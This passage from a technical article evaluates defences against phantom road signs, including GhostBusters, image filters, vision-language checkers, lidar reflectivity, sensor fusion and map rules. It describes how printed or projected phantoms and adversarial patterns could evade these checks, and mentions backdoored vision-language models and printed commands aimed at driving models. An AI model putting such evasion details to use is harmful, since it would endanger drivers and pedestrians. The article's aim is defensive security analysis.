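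The researchers trained the context network without phantoms. They took road pictures, some with a real sign in the centre and others with no sign there, and blanked out the centre of each. From about 20,700 of these pictures, the network learned which surroundings usually have a sign in the middle. It can therefore give a lower score to a sign that appears in the sky or in the middle of the road, but it was not trained to recognise advertisements.

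### The test results

Two rates describe how well a check like this works:

True positive rate = phantoms rejected ÷ all phantoms

False positive rate = genuine signs rejected ÷ all genuine signs

The second is the rate of false rejections. The final network gives each sign a score, and the car treats the sign as a phantom if the score is above a chosen threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. The researchers set it so that the system rejected none of the genuine signs in their test. At that setting it caught 99.4 per cent of the phantoms.

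The researchers photographed genuine signs by driving around city streets at night with a dashboard camera, and phantoms by driving past 40 kinds of projected sign on nine surfaces. They trained the system on 80 per cent of the pictures and tested it on the remaining 5,108. Some of the test phantoms were on surfaces missing from the training pictures, which makes the result more convincing.

The researchers also trained a single network on the same task. They have published two detection rates for it, 97.6 per cent in one account and 90.6 per cent in the patent application, both with no false rejections. GhostBusters let through 0.6 per cent of phantoms, compared with 2.4 per cent for the single network at the higher of its two rates.

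The application also lists how many phantoms the system caught with some of its networks removed:

| Networks used | Phantoms caught with no false rejections |
|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Surface and context | 98.6% |
| Surface, light and context | 66.7% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |

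The researchers take such results as evidence that each network contributes something of its own. That evidence looks weak for the context network, because adding it to the other three improved the result by only 0.1 percentage points, or two or three pictures if half of the test pictures were phantoms.

Some rows are also odd. Surface alone caught most of the phantoms, but surface and light together caught none. The likely reason is the strict threshold. A single genuine sign with an extreme score pushes the threshold so high that nearly every phantom passes, so a slightly different set of test pictures could change any row a great deal.

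The check took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card. Hardware ten times slower would take 12 milliseconds, which still fits between two frames of ordinary video. The check's networks have about a million parameters in total, compared with 138 million in VGG19, a well-known image network.

The team then put GhostBusters behind seven public sign detectors. Without it, the phantoms had fooled the detectors between 81.2 and 99.7 per cent of the time. The researchers give two inconsistent figures for the rate with GhostBusters, 0.01 per cent and an average below 1 per cent. The second is more plausible, because GhostBusters missed 0.6 per cent of phantoms at the strict threshold, and 0.01 per cent would be less than one picture in the whole test set. The smaller figure may originally have been a proportion of 0.01, which is 1 per cent.

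An attacker who knows about the check will try to fool both it and the detector. The researchers tested this with eight published evasion methods, giving the attacker full access to the networks. On average, the combined system was more accurate than any of its individual networks by over 50 per cent. This is good evidence for combining them, but a margin over networks that are failing badly doesn't show how many phantoms still got through. The researchers add that someone with a projector can't change the wall behind the image. That argument doesn't apply to print, where the attacker chooses everything on the panel around the sign.

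### How many genuine signs the car might reject

If researchers choose a threshold because it gives no false rejections in the test, the zero simply reflects that choice. It would be more useful to know how often the same threshold would reject genuine signs elsewhere.

Suppose that about 2,500 of the test pictures, roughly half, showed genuine signs. If the true rate of false rejection is p, the chance of seeing none in n pictures is (1 − p)^n. With n = 2,500, this chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.12 per cent. A perfect test score is therefore compatible with a rate as high as 0.12 per cent, or 1,200 rejections per million genuine signs. The most likely rate is lower, because the threshold lies just above the most suspicious of the 2,500 genuine signs. About one new genuine sign in 2,500 would be expected to exceed it, or 400 in a million.

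Both figures assume that the pictures are independent, but the pictures are video frames, and many must show the same sign moments apart. If the 2,500 frames contained only 100 different signs, the upper limit would be about 3 per cent. It could be higher still in daylight, in rain or in another country, since all the genuine signs were filmed on city streets at night.

Even a low rate of false rejections matters when phantoms are rare. If one sign in 10,000 were a phantom, which is surely far more than drivers meet today, a million signs would include 100 phantoms, and the check would catch about 99 of them. At the upper limit, it would also reject about 1,200 genuine signs, so only one rejection in 13 would be correct. With one phantom per million signs, only about one rejection in 1,200 would be correct.

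These rates are for single pictures, but a car normally has several pictures of each sign. The check may wrongly reject a genuine sign in one frame and accept it in the next, so the car would miss fewer genuine signs than the rates suggest. An unusual sign, such as one against a brick wall, might still fail every time. Repeated checks also raise a phantom's chance of passing at least once, from 0.6 per cent in one frame to about 6 per cent over ten independent frames.

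A carmaker could reduce the harm from false rejections by having the car respond to a suspicious sign without ignoring it completely. For example, the car could display a suspicious speed limit but wait for the driver to confirm it before changing speed. This would suit speed limits better than stop signs, because the car could drive through a junction while waiting for the driver.

### A bus advertisement in daylight

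All the phantoms in the GhostBusters tests were projected at night, but the lottery advertisement was a print, which a driver is most likely to see by day. The four cues differ greatly in how reliable they are under these conditions.

Brightness is the first cue to fail against a printed sign. A projector adds light to a surface, which makes the sign stand out at night, while a print only reflects the same daylight as everything around it. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) provides some evidence of how much daylight matters. It tests a simpler check, which looks for connected areas where red, green and blue are all close to their maximum, against an attack that adds infrared light to real signs. The check caught 98.89 per cent of the attacked pictures of a stop sign at night but only 79.25 per cent by day. For a 30 km/h sign, the figures were 89.08 and 78.39 per cent. If daylight weakens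 the cue this much for an attack that gives off light, the cue is unlikely to work against a print.

The patent application also suggests using brightness at night by lighting up the object, for instance with a flash. Unlike ordinary advertising prints, road signs usually have a reflective face that sends headlight beams back towards the car. This check could work well against printed phantoms, but the application offers it only as an idea.

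How well the surface cue works depends on what the sign is printed on. The surface network learned to detect textures such as leaves and bricks, but a poster or vinyl sheet is about as smooth as a real sign. A network trained on advertisements might learn to distinguish a lottery number from a speed limit sign by its lettering and shading, but a faithful copy of a stop sign would show no such differences.

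The researchers admit that their depth network can't distinguish a projected road sign by its flatness, because real signs are flat too, and they rely on the other networks in that case. But the depth picture also includes some of the surroundings. A sign on a post shifts against the more distant background as the car approaches, while a printed sign moves exactly with the panel around it. This difference exists in daylight and applies to both prints and screens. It isn't conclusive, because a genuine sign fixed to a wall or mounted on a large board also moves with what is around it.

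That leaves context, which is probably how most people would recognise the phantom. A network could learn that a number surrounded by lottery balls and a company logo is not a speed limit. The existing context network has learned a much cruder cue, the usual position of signs. The back of a bus can easily be at the right height and on the right side of the road. Someone who controls the artwork could make the phantom harder to detect by printing a post and some sky around it. At close range, the panel might fill the whole area the network receives.

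Retraining on advertisements should help, but a rule to ignore every sign on a vehicle would be dangerous. American school buses carry a real stop sign on an arm that swings out when children are getting on or off, and a car following that rule would drive past the bus. Maintenance lorries often carry real signs on the back as well.

As published, then, GhostBusters would probably give little protection against a bus advertisement in daylight. It might do better against a digital billboard at night, since a screen gives off its own light, but the tests did not include screens either. A fair test would use printed signs and signs on screens, both by day and at night, and keep some advertisements out of the training set.

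### Searching for adversarial patterns

An adversarial pattern depends on finely tuned details, so a defence could work by destroying or detecting them. Ma and colleagues tried both approaches against DiffSign, the attack whose patterns are made with an image generator.

The first defences tested were five filters that slightly change every camera picture before the detector receives it: JPEG compression, coarser colours, added noise and two kinds of smoothing. At high strength, all except the coarser colours made the attack less successful, but none stopped it. This is to be expected, since the attack uses patterns made from whole shapes, which remain visible after some blurring.

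Filters can also do harm. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) tested several filters on sign classifiers under a different attack, which casts a carefully shaped shadow on a real sign. JPEG compression made the attack more effective against one classifier, lowering its accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on clean signs and by 11.8 points on shadowed ones.

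The other approach searches the picture for suspicious areas and removes them. Ma and colleagues tested three such defences:

| Defence | Method | DiffSign's success | Genuine signs still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | A second detector finds patches and removes them | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | Software outlines suspicious areas and covers them | 58% | Not given |
| NutNet | A generative model finds areas unlike normal pictures | 44% | 4% |

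NAPGuard made almost no difference, since DiffSign's average success without any defence was also about 83 per cent. A car with NutNet would accept the fewest false signs of the three, 44 per cent, but it would accept only 4 per cent of the real ones, making it 11 times as likely to accept a phantom as a genuine sign. A defence's effect on attacks therefore means very little unless its effect on genuine signs is also known.

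Ma and colleagues attribute the defences' failure to the natural look of their patterns. The defences either covered both the patterns and the real signs or left both alone. A plain copy or a lookalike should be even harder for this kind of defence to detect, because it contains no tuned pattern.

### Reading the text on the sign

ContraNet, a fourth defence in the same study, checks whether a picture's content matches the detector's label. It caught the DiffSign patterns without text but missed patterns with text, even though people could not always read that text. Ma and colleagues don't give the rates, but they conclude that ContraNet gives more weight to text than to shape or texture.

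They see this as promising. If the car accepted a stop sign only when it could read the word "STOP", an attacker would have to include the word, and people would then be more likely to notice the sign. In an earlier attack that also used an image generator, 26 per cent of people saw a stop sign in the patterns when the word was missing, compared with 68 per cent when it was there.

A text check would therefore push attackers towards phantoms that a proofreader has a better chance of catching. On its own, it would not stop a plain copy, which has the right word on it, or the lottery number, which is a correctly written 30. Many signs, such as the "children crossing" warning that DiffSign imitated, have no text to check. The car would also have to read text reliably, or it would reject genuine signs that are dirty, faded or far away.

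### Vision-language models as a second opinion

A vision-language model could in principle recognise, as a human reviewer would, that a stop sign is part of a hamburger advertisement. Recent tests of such models on road signs mostly measure other abilities.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues propose running a vision-language model alongside the car's normal recogniser and sending both results to the software that plans the car's movements. They trained six models further on German road signs, because the best of them had identified only 31 per cent of signs correctly without this training. Under the shadow attack, one conventional classifier's accuracy fell from 96.2 to 23.1 per cent. NVILA, the strongest of the six on clean signs, fell from 99 to 86 per cent. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers put NVILA's accuracy under attack near 98 per cent, which doesn't match their detailed results.

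This is an advantage against tampering with genuine signs, but it helps little against phantoms. The models were asked only to identify the sign in a picture. A model that correctly identifies a printed stop sign as a stop sign would repeat the detector's mistake and appear to confirm the phantom. To catch phantoms, the model would need to see the whole scene and answer a different question, such as whether the sign applies to traffic on this road. Researchers would then have to measure how often it rejected genuine signs.

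Delay is the other difficulty. The researchers give 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for a car's perception system. NVILA, released in late 2024, took 80 milliseconds per picture, and an older model, LLaVA-7B, took 851. Both ran on a powerful server card that would be hard to fit into a car. Compressing LLaVA-7B made it slower, taking 2.2 seconds at one level of compression and 11.7 at another. Newer models may well be quicker. A check on signs can also take longer than emergency braking, as long as it finishes before the car has to respond.

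One way to avoid the delay is to use the large model only during training. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how to transfer some of its knowledge to small classifiers that could run in a car. In a physical test, the researchers stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19 per cent of it, and photographed it from four distances. Four classifiers read the sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases after this training, compared with 6 of 16 without it. This is encouraging, but the results come from one sign, no more than 4.6 metres away. The researchers did not test attackers who tune their patterns against the improved classifiers, and the attack they did test alters a real sign rather than creating a phantom one.

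*SignRAG* (2025) comes closer to the problem of advertisements. Its system finds the most similar entries in a database of signs, then uses a large model to decide which one the camera has seen. If the distance between the picture and even the closest entry is large, the system can reject the picture as something outside the database, such as an advertisement. In the test, this distance clearly separated signs in the database from other images. But an advertisement that contains a copy of a sign is much harder to reject than an ordinary one. If the detector crops the picture to the attacker's copy, the distance to the real sign will be small.

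The SignRAG system took 3.99 seconds on average and 32 seconds at worst, and its developers call it impractical for real-time use. At 50 km/h, a car travels 55 metres in the average time and about 445 metres in the longest.

A checker can also be attacked. The printed commands that Burbano and colleagues used against driving models might work on a model that reviews signs, since it processes the same scene. The checker could also come from its supplier with a backdoor. In examples from Yuan and colleagues, when a backdoored model was given an image of a speed limit sign carrying the trigger, its output was that there was no traffic sign. Its output could be poor even without the trigger. It correctly described a white board as blank, then output an instruction to turn left. If a carmaker built its recogniser and its checker on the same public model, both could have the same backdoor.

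## Confirming a sign with other sensors

Other sensors measure things that the camera's picture doesn't contain, such as the distance to each part of the scene. Nassi and colleagues suggested lidar, which measures distance with a laser, as a defence in *MobilBye* and *bAdvertisement*, but tested it in neither. They reasoned that a camera can't tell a flat picture of a sign from a three-dimensional sign. This distinction helps only partly, because a real sign is nearly flat too and an advertisement hangs on a solid bus or board, so the sensor has to detect a separate sign plate.

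### What each sensor can measure

Lidar sends out pulses of infrared laser light and times their return to build a cloud of points, each with a position and a reflection strength. A sign on a post appears as a small group of points with nothing close behind it, while a sign printed on a bus is part of a surface that extends past the sign on every side. Lidar works in daylight and darkness, but it gives little idea of what the sign means, so the car still needs a camera to read it.

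Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) note in *SoK*, a review of attacks on driving sensors, that radar works well in fog and rain but has lower resolution than cameras and lidar. An echo from the back of a bus shows that something large is there and how fast it is moving, but probably not whether a 60 cm sign on the bus is a separate object.

A stereo camera has two lenses a fixed distance apart and calculates depth from how far an object shifts between the two pictures. The uncertainty in depth is roughly

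ΔZ = Z² × e / (f × B)

where Z is the distance to the object, e the error in measuring the shift, f the focal length in pixels and B the gap between the lenses. Take a camera with lenses 20 cm apart, a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an error of a quarter of a pixel. Its depth uncertainty is about 6 cm at 10 metres and 56 cm at 30 metres. At 30 metres it could tell that a sign stands well in front of some trees, but not that a plate is a few centimetres in front of a wall. Unlike the optical flow in GhostBusters, stereo compares two pictures from the same instant, so a moving bus doesn't confuse it.

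An infrared camera with its own infrared lamp could in principle help distinguish a real sign from a printed one, because the sign's reflective face should light up while ordinary print stays dull. A car's normal camera can't do this because, according to Khan and colleagues, it has a filter that blocks wavelengths above about 700 nanometres. A thermal camera seems less promising, since a sign and a poster in the same weather may be at much the same temperature.

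### Finding the plate

*Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (Neel, Darwesh and colleagues, 2019) describes software that uses lidar to find signs from a small autonomous shuttle at Texas A&M University. The software keeps only the points with a strong reflection, removes isolated ones, and looks for a flat surface among the rest. It then checks that the surface faces the vehicle.

The shuttle sometimes detected signs from 20 metres away, but reliably only from about 10 metres, when roughly 40 points landed on the sign. It was travelling at no more than 3 metres per second. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds and, braking moderately at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 32 metres to stop, so confirmation at 10 metres would come far too late for a stop sign.

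The range is short largely because that sensor, a Velodyne VLP-16, has only 16 laser beams, spaced about two degrees apart. At 10 metres its scan lines are 35 cm apart, so only about two cross a 75 cm stop sign. A lidar with lines a tenth as far apart would still put about two on the sign at 100 metres.

The flatness test would not reject a bus advertisement, because the back of a bus is flat and faces the car behind it. The only one of the shuttle's checks that might reject it is the one on reflection strength. A defence against phantoms would also have to compare the edge of the sign in the camera image with an edge in the point cloud. Even then, a genuine sign fixed flat to a wall could look like part of the wall.

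### Reflective sheeting against ordinary print

Road signs are usually faced with retroreflective sheeting, which American regulations require, according to Neel and colleagues. The sheeting reflects a lidar pulse back to the sensor, as it does headlight beams, while paper scatters the pulse in all directions.

The lidar maker Hesai lists reflectivity values of 55 per cent for newspaper, 90 for white cardboard, 150 for glossy metal and over 300 for high-reflectivity signs. Values can exceed 100 because the scale is based on surfaces that scatter light evenly. Such a sign returns more than three times as much light as white cardboard. Ouster's *Calibrated Reflectivity* describes a similar division for its sensors, with values from 0 to 100 for scattering surfaces and 101 to 255 for retroreflective ones.

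These promising figures come from manufacturers' guides to their sensors, not from tests on phantom signs. Hesai's list doesn't include the vinyl used for bus advertisements, which is often glossy. Siemens describes a scale consistent with Velodyne's that assigns values above 100 to both shiny and retroreflective surfaces. A shiny surface returns the most light when it faces the sensor squarely, as the back of a bus roughly does, so a glossy advertisement there might pass for retroreflective sheeting, at least in one bright spot.

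The result also depends on the intensity threshold. Neel and colleagues used a minimum of 85, which was enough to find signs in daylight. If that value is comparable with the published scales, white cardboard would pass. A check meant to exclude print would need a higher threshold, and engineers would have to set it for each model of lidar. *When Geometry is not Enough*, a 2022 study of reflective markers for robot navigation, found that different sensors report widely different ranges of intensity. The study also discarded markers seen from far away or at a flat angle, because detection was unreliable.

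A higher threshold would reject more worn signs. In *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2026) used lidar to estimate the retroreflectivity of 462 signs in Columbia, Missouri. They flagged 68 for immediate replacement because the estimate was too low. A car that applied the same standard would fail to confirm about one genuine sign in seven. It could apply a lower standard, since a sign too dull for drivers at night may still be brighter than paper, but the published totals don't show how many of the 68 signs were brighter than paper.

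The same technique could help with signs on walls. The navigation study located the edges of its markers by looking for sharp changes in intensity along a flat wall. A car could likewise look for a bright patch of the right size and shape, searching only within the sign's outline because buses have other bright patches, normally including a licence plate below the advertisement. The *VLP-16 User Manual* lists licence plates among the retroreflectors that the sensor can easily detect.

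Reflectivity is particularly useful against an attacker in a printing house, who can change the artwork but not the material it is printed on. If the client ordered reflective vinyl, the whole panel would probably shine, with no separate bright patch where the phantom is. But the check has a serious gap, because a car that required a strong reflection would reject genuine electronic speed limit signs, which make their own light and may have no reflective sheeting over the number.

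### When the sensors disagree

Sensor fusion combines the outputs of several sensors into one account of the surroundings. Khan and colleagues describe two main designs. Early fusion merges the raw data before a single model looks for objects. Late fusion lets each sensor produce its own list of objects, then matches the lists wherever the outlines overlap by more than a set amount:

Overlap = area the two outlines share ÷ total area they cover

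Suppose the camera detects a 60 cm sign on a bus and the lidar detects the back of the bus, 2.5 metres wide and 3 metres high. The two detections overlap by only about 5 per cent, so the software would probably not match them. It then needs a rule for handling a sign that only the camera has detected.

When the Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian, its radar and ultrasonic sensors had nothing solid to detect. Nassi and colleagues believe the car acted on the camera's detection anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, but this is their inference, not an explanation from Tesla. The other sensors were even less useful for checking the stop sign shown on a television, because the television was a solid object and neither sensor could detect what was on its screen.

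Some invented numbers show why a designer might choose such a policy. Suppose that a genuine sign passes the camera 98 per cent of the time and a second sensor 95 per cent of the time. A phantom passes them 90 and 10 per cent of the time. If the sensors' errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Genuine signs accepted | Phantoms accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 98% | 90% |
| Both sensors must accept | 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% | 0.90 × 0.10 = 9% |
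| Either sensor may accept | 1 − 0.02 × 0.05 = 99.9% | 1 − 0.10 × 0.90 = 91% |

Requiring both sensors to detect a sign stops most phantoms but misses 69 of every 1,000 genuine signs. Accepting a detection from either sensor misses only one in 1,000 but lets through slightly more phantoms than the camera alone. Adding a sensor to catch missed objects can therefore make a car slightly easier to fool.

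A missed stop sign can send a car into crossing traffic, while a false one often causes only a delay. Genuine signs are also far more common. If cars met one phantom for every 10,000 genuine signs, switching from "either" to "both" would stop an average of 0.82 phantoms per 10,000 genuine signs but miss 680 more of the genuine ones. The switch would be worthwhile only if accepting a phantom did at least about 830 times as much harm as missing a genuine sign.

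That calculation uses an average over all roads, but an attack is concentrated in one place. Every car that passes a compromised billboard might encounter the phantom sign. The consequences of an error can also differ from sign to sign. A car could require both sensors to detect a higher speed limit sign before it speeds up, since missing that sign does little harm, and still stop for a stop sign that only the camera had detected.

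It is also doubtful that the two sensors fail independently. Zhang and colleagues note that fading and loss of retroreflectivity usually happen together, so a worn sign may fail both tests. If the sensors' failures on genuine signs overlapped as much as possible, requiring confirmation from either sensor would accept 98 per cent of those signs instead of 99.9, and requiring it from both would accept 95 per cent instead of 93.1. The safety advantage of accepting either would then be much smaller than if the failures were independent.

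A better rule would distinguish a sensor that has no clear view from one that contradicts the camera. Two or three lidar points on a distant sign are weak evidence either way, but forty points that run smoothly from the supposed sign into the back of a bus are good evidence that no separate plate is there. A car could trust the camera in the first case and reject the sign in the second, so it would not discard genuine signs beyond the lidar's useful range. The rule would help less against a fake stop sign that the car has to act on before it is close enough for lidar to check it.

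Early fusion doesn't produce a separate decision for each sensor. A single model learns how much weight to give each kind of data, and if its training examples include no phantom signs, it is unlikely to learn that a missing plate matters.

### Which vehicles could run the check

Driverless vehicles are the best candidates for this check. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) lists Waymo One, Baidu's Apollo and NVIDIA's DRIVE as systems that use several kinds of sensor. That list is five years old and may not match every current vehicle, but in 2026 Khan and colleagues still treat cameras, lidar and radar as the usual combination for autonomous road vehicles.

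The sensors in ordinary cars vary much more, by brand, model year and trim level. The Mobileye 630 PRO, for example, has none of the extra sensors that the tested Tesla carried. One reason for the difference is that cameras are cheaper than lidar and radar. None of the inputs that Autocar lists for intelligent speed assistance measures the distance to a sign.

A list of sensors also doesn't show how the software uses them. A car may use radar to follow the vehicle ahead and lidar to avoid obstacles, but detect road signs with the camera alone. The Waymo that stopped for a man in a stop sign T-shirt is a possible example, although the car may have been reacting to the man.

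### Which phantoms would pass

The table shows what a good lidar should find at close range. These are expectations based on how the sensor works, not test results.

| What the camera sees | Separate plate? | Strong reflection? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign projected onto a wall | No | No |
| Sign printed on a bus or billboard | No | Usually not, but gloss could cause one |
| Sign on a digital billboard | No | Probably not |
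| Genuine sign on a post | Yes | Yes, unless worn |
| Genuine sign flat on a wall or lorry | Hard to tell | Yes, unless worn |
| Genuine electronic sign | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Counterfeit sign with reflective sheeting | Yes | Yes |

A simple test for a solid object would reject a pedestrian projected onto the road, because nothing solid stands there, but would accept a stop sign projected onto a house, because the wall is solid. Adversarial patterns in advertisements should give the same results as other print, since tuning them changes the picture and not the surface. This gives sensor checks an advantage over the image filters that DiffSign mostly got past.

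Published attacks can fool a second sensor too. Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed objects that a system combining the two sensors failed to detect more than 90 per cent of the time. They also 3D-printed an object and recorded it with real sensors. Their attack hid obstacles, so it is limited evidence about phantom signs, but it gives good reason to doubt that the two sensors fail independently. The 2021 security analysis got past the comparison between the sensors by feeding fusion systems false lidar points that matched the camera's picture.

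Khan and colleagues found that only 7 of the 48 attack studies they reviewed dealt with sensor fusion, and that researchers often recommend adding it without testing whether it would stop the attack they demonstrated. In their own example, Khan and colleagues inserted pictures and lidar points of a phantom pedestrian into recorded driving data. Doing this on a road would take a laser or similar equipment within sight of the car. A supply-chain attacker would then lose the main benefit of a supply-chain attack, which is not having to be near the car.

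Nassi and colleagues concede that their proposal is weak against counterfeit signs. Someone would have to make such a sign and install it by the road, but a metal plate with the right symbol and reflective sheeting would then pass every test in this section. So would a genuine sign that somebody had stolen and moved, because measuring a sign can't show whether the authorities put it there.

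## Rules about time, motion, place and maps

A car can check a detected sign using facts other than its appearance, such as how long it was in view, whether it moved, and whether a map or other cars confirm it. This lets the car check for errors such as a stolen stop sign, which is made of the right material but stands in the wrong place. The checks need little extra hardware and apply to anything the recogniser reports as a sign, including a plain copy, a lottery number misread as a sign, or an adversarial pattern.

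The thresholds below are illustrative, since carmakers don't generally publish theirs. Flagging a sign means treating it as doubtful without necessarily ignoring it.

| Rule | Input | Example threshold | Decision | Genuine signs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time in view | How long the recogniser reports the same sign | 0.5 seconds | Reject if shorter | Signs hidden by a lorry for most of the approach |
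| Fixed position | The sign's estimated position from moment to moment | 10 metres of movement | Reject if it moves further | Signs on moving road-works vehicles |
| Existing value | The number and the country | The country's list of limits | Reject if not on the list | Signs on private land |
| Plausible change | The new limit, the previous limit and the type of road | Half or double the previous limit | Flag if the change is larger | Roadworks, or a village street that joins a fast road |
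| Confirmation | The sign's type, value and position | A map record within 20 metres, or reports from most recent cars | Flag if there is no match | New, temporary and variable limits |

### Time in view

A rule that ignores any sign visible for less than half a second would block the 125-millisecond phantoms that fooled the Mobileye device. It might not have blocked the stop sign in the McDonald's advertisement, which may have been visible for the full half-second.

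Carmakers can't raise the minimum viewing time very far. The European Commission requires a car to recognise a speed limit sign that has been in clear view for one second, so a car that needed longer would fail the approval test. An attacker who controls a screen could show the phantom for more than a second, and a printed phantom stays in view long enough.

The designer also has to decide whether to add separate glimpses of a sign together. Adding them lets five flashes of a tenth of a second each count as half a second, but requiring an unbroken view means a windscreen wiper can restart the count for a genuine sign. Electronic signs can cause a similar problem if their flicker makes them seem to vanish from some frames. The Commission's catalogue of road signs specifies a refresh rate of at least 1,000 times a second for variable signs so that cameras capture them correctly.

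Waiting before acting on a detected sign makes little difference for speed limits, because the cars that Wang and colleagues tested displayed a new limit only as they passed the sign. The delay matters more for stop signs. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 32 metres to stop. If it first detects the sign from 40 metres away, a half-second wait leaves 33 metres, which is barely enough. A full second leaves 26 metres, so the car must brake about a quarter harder.

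### A 30 km/h sign on the back of a bus

Suppose a bus is driving at 40 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit, and the advertisement on its back contains a phantom 30 km/h sign. In three seconds, the phantom moves about 33 metres. A real speed limit sign on a post does not move, so a car that applied the fixed-position rule would reject the phantom. With a threshold of 10 metres, it could do so after 0.9 seconds.

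To apply the rule, the car estimates the sign's position from its own position and the sign's direction and distance. A single camera can judge distance from the sign's apparent size, but only if the sign is a standard size, and an attacker can print it at any size. The change in apparent size is more useful. If a car first detects a fixed sign at distance Z and then drives d metres towards it, the sign's width in the picture grows by the factor

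Z / (Z − d)

At 40 km/h, a car covers 11 metres in a second, so a fixed sign first seen at 40 metres should look about 38 per cent wider one second later. A sign on a bus keeps the same apparent width while the car follows the bus at a steady distance, whatever the sign's real size.

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, three of the four cars stored a sign's position along with its type, so they may already calculate most of what this rule needs. It is not known whether any of them uses this information to reject moving signs.

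The rule doesn't help when the bus is stationary, and it is weak in slow traffic, since a bus at 5 km/h moves only 4 metres in three seconds. The false 100 on the Prague demonstration drive came from a bus at a stop, where this rule would be expected to fail, but one misreading can't show whether the system used the rule. A car could remember that a sign had moved and keep rejecting it after the bus stopped. That would protect a car that had followed the bus, but not one that arrived later.

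Some genuine signs move, such as those on road-works vehicles. The swing-out stop sign on an American school bus stays still while in use, so it passes the motion test, but it appears suddenly and is not on any map. A stricter rule that also rejected signs on vehicles that have just stopped would make the car ignore the school bus's sign. Exempting stop signs would prevent this, but the car would then also accept a stop sign printed on an ordinary bus.

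### Values and changes that make sense

The Commission's catalogue lists the signs each country uses. Belgium's ordinary speed limit signs run in steps of ten from 30 to 120 km/h, so a car in Belgium could discard signs reading 5 or 180. It would have to check the number before the recogniser could convert it into a familiar one, as the Mobileye device's recogniser did. The car also needs to know which country it is in. The rules let carmakers leave that setting to the driver, and a car still set to Belgium would reject a genuine 130 sign in Germany.

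A related rule limits the car's speed regardless of what the camera has read. In *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework* (2025), a guideline for the map industry, van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard describe a United Nations regulation on driver assistance that they expected to take effect in January 2025. Under it, a system may not assist the driver above the country's maximum speed limit. This would help in cases like the one in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *BMW Fiasco* (2023), in which a BMW in Britain accelerated towards 110 mph, although the highest limit there is 70.

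None of this would catch the phantom on the bus, because 30 is an ordinary limit. The plausible-change rule would miss it too, since streets often go from 50 to 30. That rule would flag a 30 on a 130 km/h motorway, where sudden slowing is more dangerous. It would also have flagged the 90 that a drone projected in a 30 km/h street in the *MobilBye* experiment. For stop signs, the car could check for a nearby junction, which might have helped the Tesla that kept stopping in the middle of a road for a billboard.

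In the article on the BMW, the safety researcher Philip Koopman suggests that a car could also measure the speed of the surrounding traffic, remember the limit from its last trip on the same road, or take the lowest of several sources. These checks would make sudden acceleration less likely, but they are less useful against a false low limit. Traffic behind a bus is often slow anyway, so its speed could seem to confirm the false limit. A car fooled by a billboard phantom on one trip would remember the false limit and use it to confirm the phantom on the next. Taking the lowest value is worse still, because a car with a map limit of 50 would always accept a phantom 30.

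### Matching a sign to a map

To compare a sign with a map, the car must first identify the road it is on. It does this by finding the stretch of road that best fits its satellite position and direction of travel. It can then check whether the map records the same sign near where the camera detected one. If the map stores only a speed limit for each stretch of road, the car can check whether the new reading matches the limit beyond the sign. The Commission accepts maps that show little more than the outlines of urban areas and the main motorways. A car with such a map could treat a 30 limit as doubtful on a motorway but not on a city street.

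Matching a car's position to a road on the map can go wrong where roads run close together. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) describes a car leaving an 80 km/h road by an exit lane with a limit of 50 km/h. A small position error placed the car on the main road, so the map gave a limit of 80. The camera also read 80, from a sign meant for the main road, so the two sources agreed on the wrong limit.

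Their prototype dealt with this by detecting lane changes and applying fixed rules. On the main road, it accepted any limit the camera read unless a plate under the sign restricted that limit to the exit lane. In the exit lane, it accepted only lower limits. It used the map's limit when the last limit it had accepted was too old and no nearby road had a different limit. The prototype worked in several difficult situations, but the researchers gave no overall error rate. It would have accepted the phantom 30, because its rules never let the map overrule a fresh camera reading.

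Earlier prototypes used Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of combining uncertain evidence. Each source divides a total weight of 1 between its answer and "don't know". Suppose the camera gives 0.9 to the phantom 30, and the map gives 0.8 to the correct limit of 50. Multiplying the weights gives four results:

| Camera | Map | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (0.9) | Don't know (0.2) | 0.18 | Supports 30 |
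| Don't know (0.1) | 50 (0.8) | 0.08 | Supports 50 |
| Don't know (0.1) | Don't know (0.2) | 0.02 | Undecided |
| 30 (0.9) | 50 (0.8) | 0.72 | Contradiction |

The standard method discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, which gives 64 per cent for 30, 29 per cent for 50 and 7 per cent undecided. The phantom scores highest because the recogniser gives it very high confidence. The discarded contradiction is large and is the best evidence in the calculation that something is wrong, so a designer worried about phantoms would do better to keep that figure and use it as an alarm.

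### When the camera and the map disagree

Always trusting the map over a detected sign can also cause errors. Bargeton and colleagues point out that a stored map can't contain temporary limits at roadworks or the changing limits on electronic signs. Maps also go out of date. The Commission requires carmakers to offer new map data at least once a year, free for the first seven years after the car was made, so even an owner who installs every update could be driving with a map that is nearly a year old.

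Suppose one genuine sign in 50 is missing from the map, and one sign in 10,000 is a phantom. A car that rejected every unmapped sign would discard about 200 genuine signs for each phantom it caught. It would also fail the European approval test.

A disagreement is still a good reason for caution. The car could display the speed limit the camera read but wait for the driver to confirm it before changing speed, as with a sign that fails an image check. A false 30 limit would then cause an annoying warning instead of unexpected braking.

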